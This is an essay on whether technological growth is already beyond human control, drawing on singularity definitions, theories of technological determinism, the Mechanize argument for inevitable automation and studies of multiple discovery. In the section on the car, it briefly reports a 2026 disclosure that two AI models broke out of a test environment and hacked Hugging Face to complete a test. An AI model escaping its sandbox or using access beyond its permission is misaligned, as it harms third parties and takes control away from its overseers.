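# Whether technological growth is already beyond human control, and what that means for forecasts of AI

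## What it means to say that technological growth is beyond control

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological growth becomes uncontrollable and irreversible, with results nobody can foresee. *What is the technological singularity?* (Mucci, 2024), an IBM primer, defines it in nearly those words, and similar definitions are common. Most people who use the term expect the singularity to come in the future, from artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses human intelligence and can improve itself.

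In an undated essay, Blake Elias takes the usual definition literally and asks whether technological growth is under human control now, and whether it ever was. If it never was, part of the definition has nothing to do with AI and applies to the age of steam about as well as to any future. This matters for AI forecasting because every forecast assumes something about how much people can change the outcome.

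Several heads of technology companies announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) lists Elon Musk in January, Sam Altman of OpenAI in July, and the founders of the payments company Stripe, who told investors in August that the world had entered it "as of January 1st". These are mostly claims about speed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun, meaning that AI makes science and technology move so quickly that people struggle to keep up (Clark, 2026, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*). But Clark also described the speech as being about the benefits that humanity can share if it exercises "proper foresight and restraint", which suggests that people still have some control. The word "singularity" therefore now covers both a claim about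 speed and a claim about control, and a person can accept either without the other.

### Where the definition comes from

The term "singularity" goes back to one sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial article in which Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology. That progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human life as we know it could not continue. The sentence is Ulam's summary, without quotation marks, though writers often quote it as von Neumann's own remark, and it is unclear which of them used the word. In a letter sent with the first draft, Ulam (1957) called the article "written in haste". The sentence mentions neither control nor intelligent machines, and it directly follows von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in abstract science.

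In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or stops behaving well, as 1/x does at zero. Elias thinks the metaphor is too strong. Scientists discard models all the time, often just because a better one has turned up, so a future in which people have to discard their models need not contain anything like a singularity.

*Can we survive technology?* (1955), an essay for *Fortune* magazine, gives von Neumann's own views, which bear more directly on control than Ulam's sentence does. He argues that since the eighteenth century, faster machines had done little to shorten most processes, because human reaction times and habits set how long those took. States, firms and armies instead used the extra speed to do the same things in the same time over larger areas, and the room to expand absorbed the strains that technology produced. By the 1940s they were running out of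 room on Earth. Von Neumann therefore did not blame the resulting crisis on accident or human error. He thought that banning one obnoxious technology would not end it, because the parts of technology depend on each other so closely that only an end to all technological progress would do. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote. He gave up on steering the growth of technology but kept some hope that people could cope with it through a sequence of "small, correct decisions", which he expected them to make from day to day or year to year.

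*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, made loss of control part of the definition. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Ulam's sentence and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge considered the essence to be the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which he expected between 2005 and 2030. He predicted that such minds would build still better ones at shorter and shorter intervals, "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and that existing models of the world would stop working. He thought that without superhuman minds there would be only a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

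Vinge also made a less noticed argument about control, concerning the years before any superhuman intelligence exists. He argued that work would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it, because each advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. In this argument, human rivalry is beyond control. If the argument is right, growth was already unstoppable in 1993, when no superhuman intelligence existed. Vinge thought people could still set the initial conditions, since they start the process, much as a small push can decide how an avalanche begins. But he admitted that nobody may know which push is the right one.

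The word "irreversible" does not appear in Ulam's sentence. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, used "irreversibly" in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he wrote that very rapid technological change would leave human life "irreversibly transformed". Mucci instead describes the growth of technology as irreversible, which is a vaguer claim because it is not obvious what reversing growth would involve.

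### A singularity in the past

If the definition does not strictly require superhuman machines, something in history may already fit it. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, a blog post he introduced as a "semi-crank pet notion", the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) argued that the singularity was the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918. He listed what believers in the singularity expect and argued that each item had already happened. In his account, technology grew exponentially, in ways that even geniuses failed to extrapolate. Human life changed massively and disorientingly, people overcame old limits of distance and time, and they embraced the fusion of humanity with machines.

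The expectation most relevant to control is that of vast, inhuman systems that process information and keep expanding. Shalizi's candidates are markets and bureaucracies, which operate without regard even for the people who make them up. He adds that such systems have no purposes and are not intelligent in the way people are, but they calculate constantly and draw in more and more of the world. On this account, growth can escape human control even when people do all the work.

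Others date the same story differently. The economic historian Brad DeLong divides it into a first stage from 1750 to 1870, which opened up new possibilities, and a second from 1870 to 2010, which set the patterns for what came after. The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson tells it through his mother, who as a child travelled overnight by steamboat to reach the nearest city and lived to take a call from a daughter in Thailand. Bisson thinks technological growth has been slowing since, and hopes people will now learn to control what they inherited.

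A reply to Shalizi in The New Atlantis argues that a singularity which can pass unnoticed, or whose occurrence is open to debate, cannot be the one its believers hope for. That is a fair point about the believers, but it does not bear on control, since people can lose control of something without noticing. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) makes an objection that does bear on control, which is that no past transition was a singularity in the strict sense, because new norms and institutions eventually made each disruption governable. Shalizi and Makrehchi may not disagree. Nobody steered the industrial revolution as it happened, but factory laws did come later. Whether that counts as human control depends on what humans are supposed to be controlling.

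### Control over what, and by whom

Controlling something means being able to choose among several outcomes and get roughly the chosen one. Influence is weaker because it affects the outcome without determining it. Elias says technological growth is already beyond control but grants that "humans influence it", and much of the disagreement is about where to draw the line between influence and control.

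People might control the direction of technology (which technologies they develop), its pace (how fast they develop them) or its use (what they do with the results). The boldest denial of control is about direction. According to this inevitability claim, roughly the same technologies will arrive in roughly the same order whatever people choose. Someone who believes this can still think that a treaty could delay an invention by twenty years, or that laws could keep it out of most people's hands.

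The meaning of "beyond human control" also depends on who is supposed to have the control. An engineer can refuse to work on a weapon that others still build, a firm can cancel a product that a competitor then sells, and a state can ban a technology that its neighbours keep developing. The phrase might mean that no individual controls the growth of technology, which is close to a truism, or that no firm or state does. It might also mean that all of humanity acting together could not control it, which is a very strong claim.

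Elias argues that individuals, society and technology all shape one another, but not equally. Society affects most people more than they affect it, and groups, not individuals, produce most important technology. But society does not control itself, so it does not control how it makes technology, and one could say that technological growth is already beyond human control. Elias connects this with the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who in 1954 was already treating technology as more than a tool or a human activity. Elias also wonders whether the seventy years since then count as "post-singularity".

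However, Elias adds that technological growth would stop if all people disappeared tomorrow. Data centres would rust, factories would halt, and self-driving cars would run out of battery. Technological growth depends on people even if nobody directs it, and Elias suggests that this may be the real basis for saying that humans are in control. He proposes watching for the moment when technology could maintain and improve itself without people, as it might if AI came to do research unaided.

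People can be necessary to a process without any one of them being able to stop it. The drivers in a traffic jam could end it together, but none of them could end it alone. The reservation that technological growth needs people therefore counts heavily against the claim that humanity as a whole could not stop it, but much less against the claim that no existing person, company or government can.

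In practice, calling technological growth "irreversible" means that nobody can undo it without unacceptable losses. Undoing it may require eliminating knowledge, withdrawing products already in circulation or ending a society's dependence on them. Being able to predict growth is also different from being able to control it, just as astronomers can predict eclipses but can't prevent them.

### The car

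In the case of the car, different questions about control have different answers. According to *Faster Than Life*, a history of technology, about 1,000 tons of horse dung fell on London's streets each week in 1851, and about 1,000 tons each day a generation later. By the end of the century, some people were predicting that the big cities would drown in it. Then the combustion engine arrived, without any city government having ordered it. Whether something like the car was bound to come is a question about direction, and so is whether it was bound to burn petrol, given that steam and electric cars were also on sale around 1900.

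From 1865 to 1896, British law limited self-propelled vehicles on public roads to at most four miles an hour. A state could evidently slow the pace of the car's development at home, but not in France or Germany, where engineers went on building cars. Governments also control much of how cars are used, through driving licences, speed limits and rules about which side of the road to drive on, and they tighten or relax those rules fairly often.

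When Bisson's uncle Jim bought a Ford, he did so freely, and it brought the nearest city within an hour's reach. Once most households had made the same choice, shops and employers could move to wherever drivers could get to them. A later household in the same county could still do without a car, but doing so had become much harder, even though nobody had decided that it should.

A country that stopped selling cars would have few left after a few decades, because cars wear out. Its suburbs, supermarkets and ambulance services would still depend on them, and rebuilding around something else would take generations and a lot of money. Nobody could remove the knowledge of how to build an engine, because it is in too many books and heads.

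Each car mostly does what its driver wants, but controlling a machine is different from controlling the growth of technology. Discussions of AI often confuse the two. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find material that would help them complete the test. CEO Sam Altman's remark that "we're now, like, in the singularity" came out days later, and ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported the disclosure and the remark together. But a company can temporarily lose control of a model and still be able to decide whether to train the next one. It can also have models that do exactly what it wants, yet feel unable to stop building stronger ones because its rivals will not stop.

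The older literature contains worries about controlling a single machine and about controlling technological growth. The statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes, wrote in the 1960s that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge's argument about bans concerns growth, and he thought that failing to control growth would make it harder to control individual machines, because rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour the dangerous versions.

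### What would count as evidence

Evidence for one of these claims can easily be mistaken for evidence for another. The fact that several people invented the telephone at about the same time may be evidence about the direction of technological growth, but not about whether a government could have regulated telephones. The table lists what we would expect to see if each claim were true, and what would count against it.

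| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody controls direction | Inventors with no contact make the same things; separate societies develop them in a similar order | Separate societies take lastingly different paths; a workable and wanted technology stays undeveloped for generations |
| Nobody controls pace | Bans and pauses move the work elsewhere and the world's most advanced projects lose no time | A decision, and not a technical obstacle, delays a technology everywhere by years |
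| Nobody controls use | Forbidden uses spread anyway | A use declines after a rule against it, while the technology remains available |
| Knowledge is irreversible | Techniques survive bans and the death of their inventors | People lose a technique and have to work it out again |
| Products in circulation are irreversible | Withdrawn products stay in use or come back | A phase-out removes nearly all of them |
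| Dependence is irreversible | Societies that try to give up a technology suffer badly and take it up again | A society replaces something it relied on and keeps going |
| Nobody can foresee the results | Dated forecasts do no better than guesses | Forecasters get the general outcome right well ahead of time |

Some of this evidence is hard to interpret. People can have control without using it, so the fact that nobody steered the spread of the car does not show that nobody could have. Cases in which someone seriously tried to control a technology are better evidence, though giving up one that did not work, or that nobody much wanted, does not demonstrate restraint. Lists of inventions are also biased toward technologies that nobody stopped, because a technology that people chose not to build leaves no products and often little paperwork.

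A ban that has held for thirty years is good evidence that people can control the pace of technological growth. It is weaker evidence that they can control its direction, because someone who believes the banned technology is inevitable can always answer that thirty years is not very long.

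## Theories that technology follows a fixed course

Anyone who thinks that technology follows a fixed course needs to explain what keeps it there. The reason could be that knowledge can only build up in a certain order, that people have handed their decisions over to calculations of efficiency, that they never ask where technology is taking them, or that they would like to stop but have rivals who won't. The conditions that could change technology's course depend on which explanation is right. A single world government, for example, would remove the pressure from rivals but wouldn't change the order in which discoveries have to be made.

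### Why inventions might come in a fixed order

The economist Robert Heilbroner made one of the best-known arguments for a fixed order in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists, and argued that machines have to arrive in a particular sequence. In his view the technical conquest of nature follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", so no society gets to hydroelectric plants before it has mastered steam, or to nuclear power before it has lived with electricity. He limited the claim to societies that want to develop such technology.

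Heilbroner admitted he knew of no empirical studies to build on, but offered three pieces of evidence he called suggestive. Inventors often make the same invention at the same time, as if they were working along one frontier. Technology also seems to advance without sudden leaps: nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. And many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years, which would be odd if inventions appeared at random.

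The lack of leaps is weak evidence for a single path, because inventions would have prerequisites even if technology could develop along many branches. Being willing to make predictions is also much easier than making good ones. In a footnote, Heilbroner quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying, four ways to make uranium explosive and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Heilbroner took these clusters as a sign that inventions have common causes, and they probably do. Once people have light engines and want to fly, someone will likely manage it, but if there are 21 ways to fly, which one they use looks much less fixed.

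His two deeper reasons are harder to dispute. People cannot build what they do not know how to build, so the knowledge of each age limits what it can make. They also need what he called material competence. Hero of Alexandria made a steam-powered toy in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needs large iron cylinders made accurately enough for a piston to fit. James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make them even in the eighteenth century. Other industries also have to change along with the new machine, which takes specialised firms and capital, and capital accumulates slowly. These limits explain why some inventions cannot come early, but the inevitability claim also requires a reason why people must make an invention once it becomes possible, and the limits do not provide one.

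Heilbroner was more careful about whether machines determine the kind of society people live in. Steam-powered mills needed workers who came to the factory and kept to its hours. But the Soviet Union used much the same machines as the capitalist countries, so he thought Marx would have been closer to the truth had he written "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist". Heilbroner held that machines strongly influence social relations without determining them, and he called this view "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher William James.

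He also granted that societies help to direct technology. Manufacturers in France and England independently tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the system did not spread in either country because governments and buyers showed too little interest. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. Heilbroner concluded that technological determinism is a problem of a particular period, in which markets and science have released technical change but the institutions for guiding it are still rudimentary. He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967, which suggests he did not think the lack of control was permanent.

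### Efficiency and drift

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul took a darker view in *The Technological Society*, written in the 1950s. By "technique" he meant any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, including propaganda, police work and office organisation as well as machinery. He thought that until the eighteenth century people adopted or ignored techniques for many reasons, and that a Roman who disliked the Empire could leave and live as a hermit. In modern societies, he thought, people have to adopt "the one best way". He compared choosing between two methods to deciding whether 3 or 4 is bigger, where nobody has any say in the answer.

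Ellul called the resulting growth self-augmentation. Thousands of people make small improvements, and once enough have accumulated, almost anyone with the right training can take the next step, so it hardly matters who does. The new technique makes others possible, as the internal-combustion engine did for the car and the submarine. It also creates problems that only more technique can solve. His example is the waste-disposal unit in the kitchen sink, which polluted rivers and so forced people to find new ways of purifying them.

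Ellul condensed this into two laws: technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation, and it tends to grow geometrically because techniques combine. He did not work out the numbers, but ten techniques form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the number of techniques roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If combinations of any size count, ten techniques allow about a thousand and twenty about a million, and that growth is geometric. Most combinations are useless, though, and someone still has to find the good ones.

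The comparison with 3 and 4 is the weak point because it works only if a single number ranks the methods, and somebody has to decide what that number measures. Ellul treats some firms' decision to give up high production for steadier production as one more improvement in method, but those firms were choosing between two different goals. He also knew that companies bought the patents on better machines and left the machines unused, which looks like people overruling technique. He answered that technical progress would destroy capitalism because capitalism obstructed it, but this has not happened in the some seventy years since.

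Ellul and Heilbroner also disagree about prediction. Heilbroner took the predictability of technology as evidence that it follows a fixed sequence. Ellul thought that because technique grows by itself, nobody could know even a short time ahead where the next invention would appear.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, took up Ellul's theme but put more of the responsibility on people. According to The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, he wanted to ask what governs a technological society as well as who governs it. Much of his answer was drift, as when nobody limited the rising noise in cities before it became a health hazard, though anyone could have foreseen it. The people a new technology will harm often do not know it until the damage is done, so they organise too late. Modern societies also count on technology to do more than anyone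 intended, because many of the surprises are welcome, and they treat a demand to know the results in advance as hostility to progress. Winner called this a "voluntary determinism". In a passage that Mars Hill Audio reprints, he described a related habit, "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they have.

Winner later rejected the cruder version of the theory in *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, where he called it naive to think that technology develops only through an internal dynamic of its own. If he is right about drift, people lack control largely because they do not try to have it, and they could in principle start. But he doubted that more research on side effects would be enough, because he thought the problem was what people wanted from technology.

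### Bicycles and synthetic petrol

In a 1984 study of the bicycle, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker directly challenged the idea of the one best way. In the 1870s and 1880s, athletic young men admired the high-wheeled penny-farthing because it was fast and took nerve to ride. Many women and older men thought it was dangerous because it could throw its rider over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker argued that it worked for one group and failed for the other, so nobody could rank the designs without first deciding whose problem counted. The air-filled tyre had a similar history. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at it until riders using it started winning races. Then they wanted it for speed. On this account, people settle on a design when the groups that care about it stop disagreeing, and it seems to have been the best all along only in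 hindsight.

This is stronger evidence against the view that designs follow a fixed course than against the view that capabilities do. The groups wanted different things from a bicycle, but most people wanted to avoid falling headfirst. The low-wheeled "safety" bicycle displaced the penny-farthing in many countries within about a decade, and most bicycles still have roughly the same layout.

The historian Thomas Hughes thought that both sides could be right at different times. He used the term "technological momentum" to describe how a young technology is open to deliberate control but becomes hard to steer as people build factories, careers and investments around it. His early case was the German company BASF, which learned before the First World War to make ammonia from hydrogen at high pressure. Its engineers then used their skills and equipment to make methanol and, after BASF had merged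 into IG Farben, petrol from coal. The petrol cost too much to compete, and in 1933 IG Farben obtained a guaranteed price from the Nazi government, an outcome nobody had planned when the first ammonia plant opened.

Momentum and Winner's point about people who organise too late together imply a problem of timing. A technology is easiest to steer when it is new, but at that stage hardly anyone knows what to avoid.

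### How competition selects technologies

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to sort out the dispute between determinists and those, such as Pinch and Bijker, who hold that society constructs technology. Critics mostly use "technological determinism" to dismiss a view, but Dafoe used it more generously, for a family of claims that put greater emphasis on technology's autonomy or its power to shape society. A theorist can hold one of these claims more strongly than the other, as Heilbroner did when he made a strong claim about the sequence of machines and a softer one about their effects on society.

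Dafoe argued that both schools can be right within limits, which he called scope conditions, and that the most important is the scale of analysis. A historian who studies one country over ten years will see engineers, customers and officials arguing about what to build. One who compares many societies over several centuries may see them end up with similar technologies however the local arguments went. Dafoe's explanation is "military-economic adaptationism", a form of competitive selection that works roughly like this:

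1. Several societies compete, and no authority above them can settle the contest.
2. They use different technologies and ways of organising themselves, whether through invention, belief or accident.
3. Some of these differences bring more wealth or military strength.
4. Societies with the advantage grow, and their rivals copy them, fall behind or lose their independence.
5. After enough time, most surviving societies use the advantageous technologies, even if few people wanted that result.

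People make choices at every step, but some choices put them at a competitive disadvantage. The argument therefore doesn't require technology to have a will of its own. Dafoe treated this as one case of a more general theory of selection, which also allows for the preferences and disputes that Pinch and Bijker described.

Japan, for example, restricted contact with foreigners for over two centuries under the Tokugawa shoguns, who faced little outside pressure. In 1853 an American squadron that included steam warships arrived to demand that the country open up. Within twenty years a new government had abolished the feudal domains, introduced conscription and opened a railway. Japan avoided being conquered because it made these changes in time.

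A small difference in growth can eventually make it much harder for a society that refuses a technology to match the defence spending of one that adopts it. Suppose two societies start with economies of equal size, and one adopts a technology that lets it grow by 3% a year while the other refuses it and grows by 1%. After t years, the first economy is (1.03/1.01)^t times as large as the second. The gap is only 8% after four years, which a government could easily ignore. After 50 years, the first economy has grown about 4.4-fold and the second about 1.6-fold, making the first about 2.7 times as large. If the richer society spends 3% of its output on defence, the poorer one has to spend 8% to match it. If the technology instead raised growth to 20% a year, the same gap would open in under six years.

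But a society can keep its own ways beside a larger one, as many small countries do. Selection works only if the larger society uses its size to pressure the smaller one, or if people in the smaller one want what the larger one has.

Competition can also push both sides into an outcome neither wants. In the table below, societies A and B each decide whether to adopt a technology. The numbers rank the outcomes for each society from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

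| | B restrains itself | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A adopts | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Whatever B does, A does better by adopting. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B restrains itself, and 2 instead of 1 if B adopts. B reasons the same way, so both adopt and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained themselves. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

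An enforceable agreement can make restraint the better choice. If we treat the numbers as amounts and subtract a penalty of 2 from any society that adopts, adopting alone brings 2 instead of 4, and adopting together brings 0 instead of 2. Restraint is then better whatever the other side does. If inspectors sometimes miss violations, the penalty may have to be larger. A penalty of 4 works as long as they catch more than a quarter of violations.

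Repeated rounds can help even without a treaty, since each side can threaten to adopt for good if the other ever does. With these payoffs, the threat works if both sides care about each coming round at least half as much as the present one. It fails if adopting once gives one side a lead so decisive that the other can no longer retaliate.

So competitive selection requires rivals, an advantage that is large and quick, and no agreement that the rivals can enforce. It is weak where a substitute works nearly as well or the benefits take decades to arrive. It can also fail if the technology endangers whoever adopts it. If the value of adopting alone falls from 4 to 2.5, each side would rather hold back as long as it trusts the other to do so. Whether advanced AI is such a technology depends on how much its builders fear it, and rivals may well disagree about that. Selection also works only on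 technologies that somebody has already developed or could copy, so it gives a good reason to expect useful inventions to spread, but a weaker one to expect any particular invention to appear.

### The argument from Mechanize

In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, applied this kind of reasoning to AI. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compared humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but it will reach the valley floor. Their argument is roughly this:

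1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, in an order that nobody designed.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, someone soon makes the invention, and separate societies reach similar solutions because there is often only one efficient one.
3. Attempts to forgo a technology fail if it gives adopters a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage.
4. AI that replaces workers entirely will give such an advantage over AI that only assists them.
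5. So people will build AI that replaces workers entirely, whatever anyone decides now.
6. The benefits of full automation far exceed the costs, so it is better to have it sooner.

They conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Mechanize sells what its founders call inevitable, which is a good reason to check their argument carefully but not to think it false. Luke Drago, one of their main critics, also has a stake. He wrote his reply, *Technocalvinism*, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is trying to build AI that individuals own and use to stay competitive at work.

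The first premise is Heilbroner's and is mostly true. To support the second, Barnett and colleagues rely on repeated inventions and on similarities between the Aztecs and the Spanish. They also give an example from AI, inferring from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. Drago emphasizes the decisions people made in the same history. Google published the design that language models are built on, wealthy donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people there did not expect it to succeed. Neither account refutes the other. These decisions may have brought forward something that would have happened anyway, but in that case people still influenced when it happened.

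The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Drago notices is narrower than the essay's earlier claim. Early in the essay, technologies emerge almost spontaneously once conditions allow, but later only those with overwhelming advantages are unstoppable. The narrower claim excludes nuclear power because it has substitutes, and human cloning because its benefits would take too long to arrive. Drago calls the position unfalsifiable because the only test of whether a technology's advantage is decisive is whether people develop it. I don't think that is quite fair in the case of cloning, since anyone could have said beforehand that a clone would take about two decades to grow up.

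But the premise would be easier to test if its defenders rated the advantages of several technologies before anyone knew which ones people would give up.

Barnett and colleagues support the fourth premise by comparing two ways to clean rooms. A person with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Simple arithmetic supports their argument. If AI did 90% of the work in an economy instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old speed, output could rise at most tenfold, because the people would still need a tenth of the original time. Automating their share would remove that limit, so the last few tasks could matter a great deal, provided that machines can do them and customers do not care who does.

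Drago's best reply is that the cheapest option depends partly on what people have already chosen to build. Solar power was once far too expensive to compete, but governments subsidised it anyway, and manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they made more of them. Prices fell by roughly a fifth for each doubling of total production, a rate at which ten doublings cut the price by about 90%. Drago hopes that AI which assists people could improve in the same way. In 2025 he could point out that autonomous agents were still clumsy, but they now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI that assists people has to compete with these agents, and Drago admits he cannot guarantee that it will.

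### Eventually and now

Even if Mechanize were right about all of this, the claim that someone will eventually build a technology would not imply that choices made now don't matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a careful version of that claim, the technological completion conjecture, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture doesn't specify when or in what order these capabilities will arrive, or which designs will provide them. Bostrom thought it compatible with trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, an approach he called differential technological development.

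Suppose that under one policy there is a 20% chance each year that someone builds a certain technology, and under another policy a 5% chance. Under either policy, the chance that it arrives within a century is over 99%. But the chance that it arrives within ten years is 89% under the first policy and 40% under the second, and the average wait is 5 years compared with 20. Someone who checked only whether the technology existed after a century would conclude that the choice of policy made no difference.

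Barnett and colleagues accept part of this. They write that delay or regulation may be possible, and they want to hasten automation, which makes sense only if people can change its pace. Drago thinks their recruiting shows that they don't really believe automation is inevitable, since nobody needs to work for something inevitable. That is a poor argument, because a person can be sure that a town will get a bridge and still work to get it built sooner. However, one company can hasten a technology by itself, while delaying it usually takes restraint from everyone close to building it.

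The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that the Mechanize argument assumes humanity's present lack of coordination is permanent. Kulveit grants that humanity does not act much like a single agent today, but thinks it is becoming more like one, and that a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose which technologies to develop. The objection challenges the condition that rivals have no enforceable agreement. It is a good objection to the word "inevitable", but a weaker reason for confidence that humanity will control the technology, since coordination would have to improve before the technology arrives, which Kulveit describes as a race between the two.

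In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts far more of the determinism. Keller thinks much about a society follows from how it produces things, even from whether its farmers grow rice, which needs shared irrigation, or wheat, which a family can manage alone. But Keller argues that a general tendency doesn't settle every outcome. Water tends to run downhill, yet plenty of it never reaches the bottom of the sea, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Keller's better example is the British Empire. It was too expensive to last, so its end may have been inevitable, but the deaths that came with it were not. Canada and Australia gained their independence slowly and peacefully, whereas India's came with hundreds of thousands of deaths and the displacement of millions.

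Keller sees determinism as a reason to worry about AI, because governments that no longer need their citizens' work may have less reason to treat them well. Keller also considers the harm done by delay, including deaths in car crashes while lobbies hold up self-driving cars. Barnett and colleagues give great weight to such harm, especially from delayed cures. But Drago points out that Barnett himself had estimated earlier in 2025 that human wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years. Mechanize answers that people would live on investments, welfare and charity. It would be much easier for workers to save and for governments to set up the necessary payments with twenty years' warning than with five.

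## Repeated inventions and societies that developed apart

A direct test of the inevitability claim would require stopping hundreds of inventions and seeing whether each came anyway, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. If several people make the same invention without knowing of each other, it would probably have arrived without any one of them. Societies that had no contact for thousands of years come fairly close to separate runs of history. Heilbroner cited repeated inventions, and the founders of Mechanize cited both kinds of evidence.

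### Why a list of examples gives no rate

Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent for the telephone on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray reached the same office. Cases like this are easy to find. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, describes how they went through scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries between 1420 and 1901. The sociologist Robert Merton had 261 cases by 1961, or 264 by another count. He remarked that the idea of multiple discovery was itself a multiple discovery, since writers had kept coming up with it since the early nineteenth century. The longest list, by Dean Simonton, has 1,434 cases and took a decade of searching by hand, according to Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*

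Some of the famous examples of repeated invention are weaker than they look. Kelly credits John Napier, Henry Briggs and Joost Bürgi with logarithms, but Briggs took up the subject after reading Napier's book. Of the other two men, only Bürgi might have produced logarithms without Napier.

Even a flawless list would not show what share of discoveries were multiples, because the collectors did not list the discoveries that only one person made. The 148 multiples would be about half of the total if scientists made 300 comparable discoveries between 1420 and 1901, but one in a thousand if they made 148,000. Multiples are also easier to notice, because historians write about lawsuits between rivals, such as the one between Bell's company and the owner of Gray's rights, which ended in 1879.

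### How often people make the same discovery

Measuring the rate of independent discovery requires starting with a whole population of ideas and counting how many had more than one independent discoverer. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts. In a 1966 survey, Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. Of these, 63% said it had happened at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If the average project was half finished, roughly 2.5% of projects end this way.

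Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, have better records than most scientists because they deposit nearly all their finished models in one database, usually before they publish. Hill and Stein searched these deposits for teams that had independently worked on the same or closely related proteins, and found such overlaps for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. Painter and colleagues found that 5.6% of new technical terms in evolutionary medicine were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks that figure is too high, because one author may have written several of the papers, and considers 2–3% a plausible rate for science.

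Patents give a far lower figure. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied earlier, so the patent office had to decide between applicants who claimed the same invention. It issued 1,329 such decisions from 1998 to 2014, equal to 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications, even if every dispute was a real case of double invention. Clancy also used rejected applications to estimate roughly that people might reinvent up to 8% of patented inventions within a decade. He does not rely much on this estimate, because some of those applicants may have been copying, while others who had the same idea may have found the earlier patent and given up.

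At rates this low, most ideas could easily be lost if their discoverers dropped them. If there is a 2–3% chance each year that someone else publishes a dropped idea, the chance that it stays unpublished for twenty years is 54–67%. But most papers are not very important, and Clancy argues that important problems attract many more people. In the protein database, the most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that several teams solved independently averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. If the annual chance is 10% for an important idea, the chance that it stays unpublished for twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main ideas in human knowledge would survive the loss of individual discoverers, but that the "branches and twigs" might not.

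A survey of famous inventions is consistent with this. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) examined about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970, drawn from a Wikipedia list of inventions with profound and lasting effects. For each, he looked for other people who had described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, made a serious attempt to build it, or succeeded or come close. He found at least one of these for 105 inventions (55%), and a second success or near-success for 72 (38%). The 38% figure is about 1,900 times the rate in the patent disputes. British inventors alone made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, and seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other. The rate varied little over the period or between kinds of invention.

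Potter's broadest category includes ideas that nobody could yet carry out. Julius Lilienfeld patented something like a transistor in 1926, probably without building one, since the materials of the time were not good enough. Potter counts the patent because it suggests that someone else would have thought of the transistor if Bell Labs had not. That inference is reasonable, but the patent is weaker evidence about when a working transistor would have arrived.

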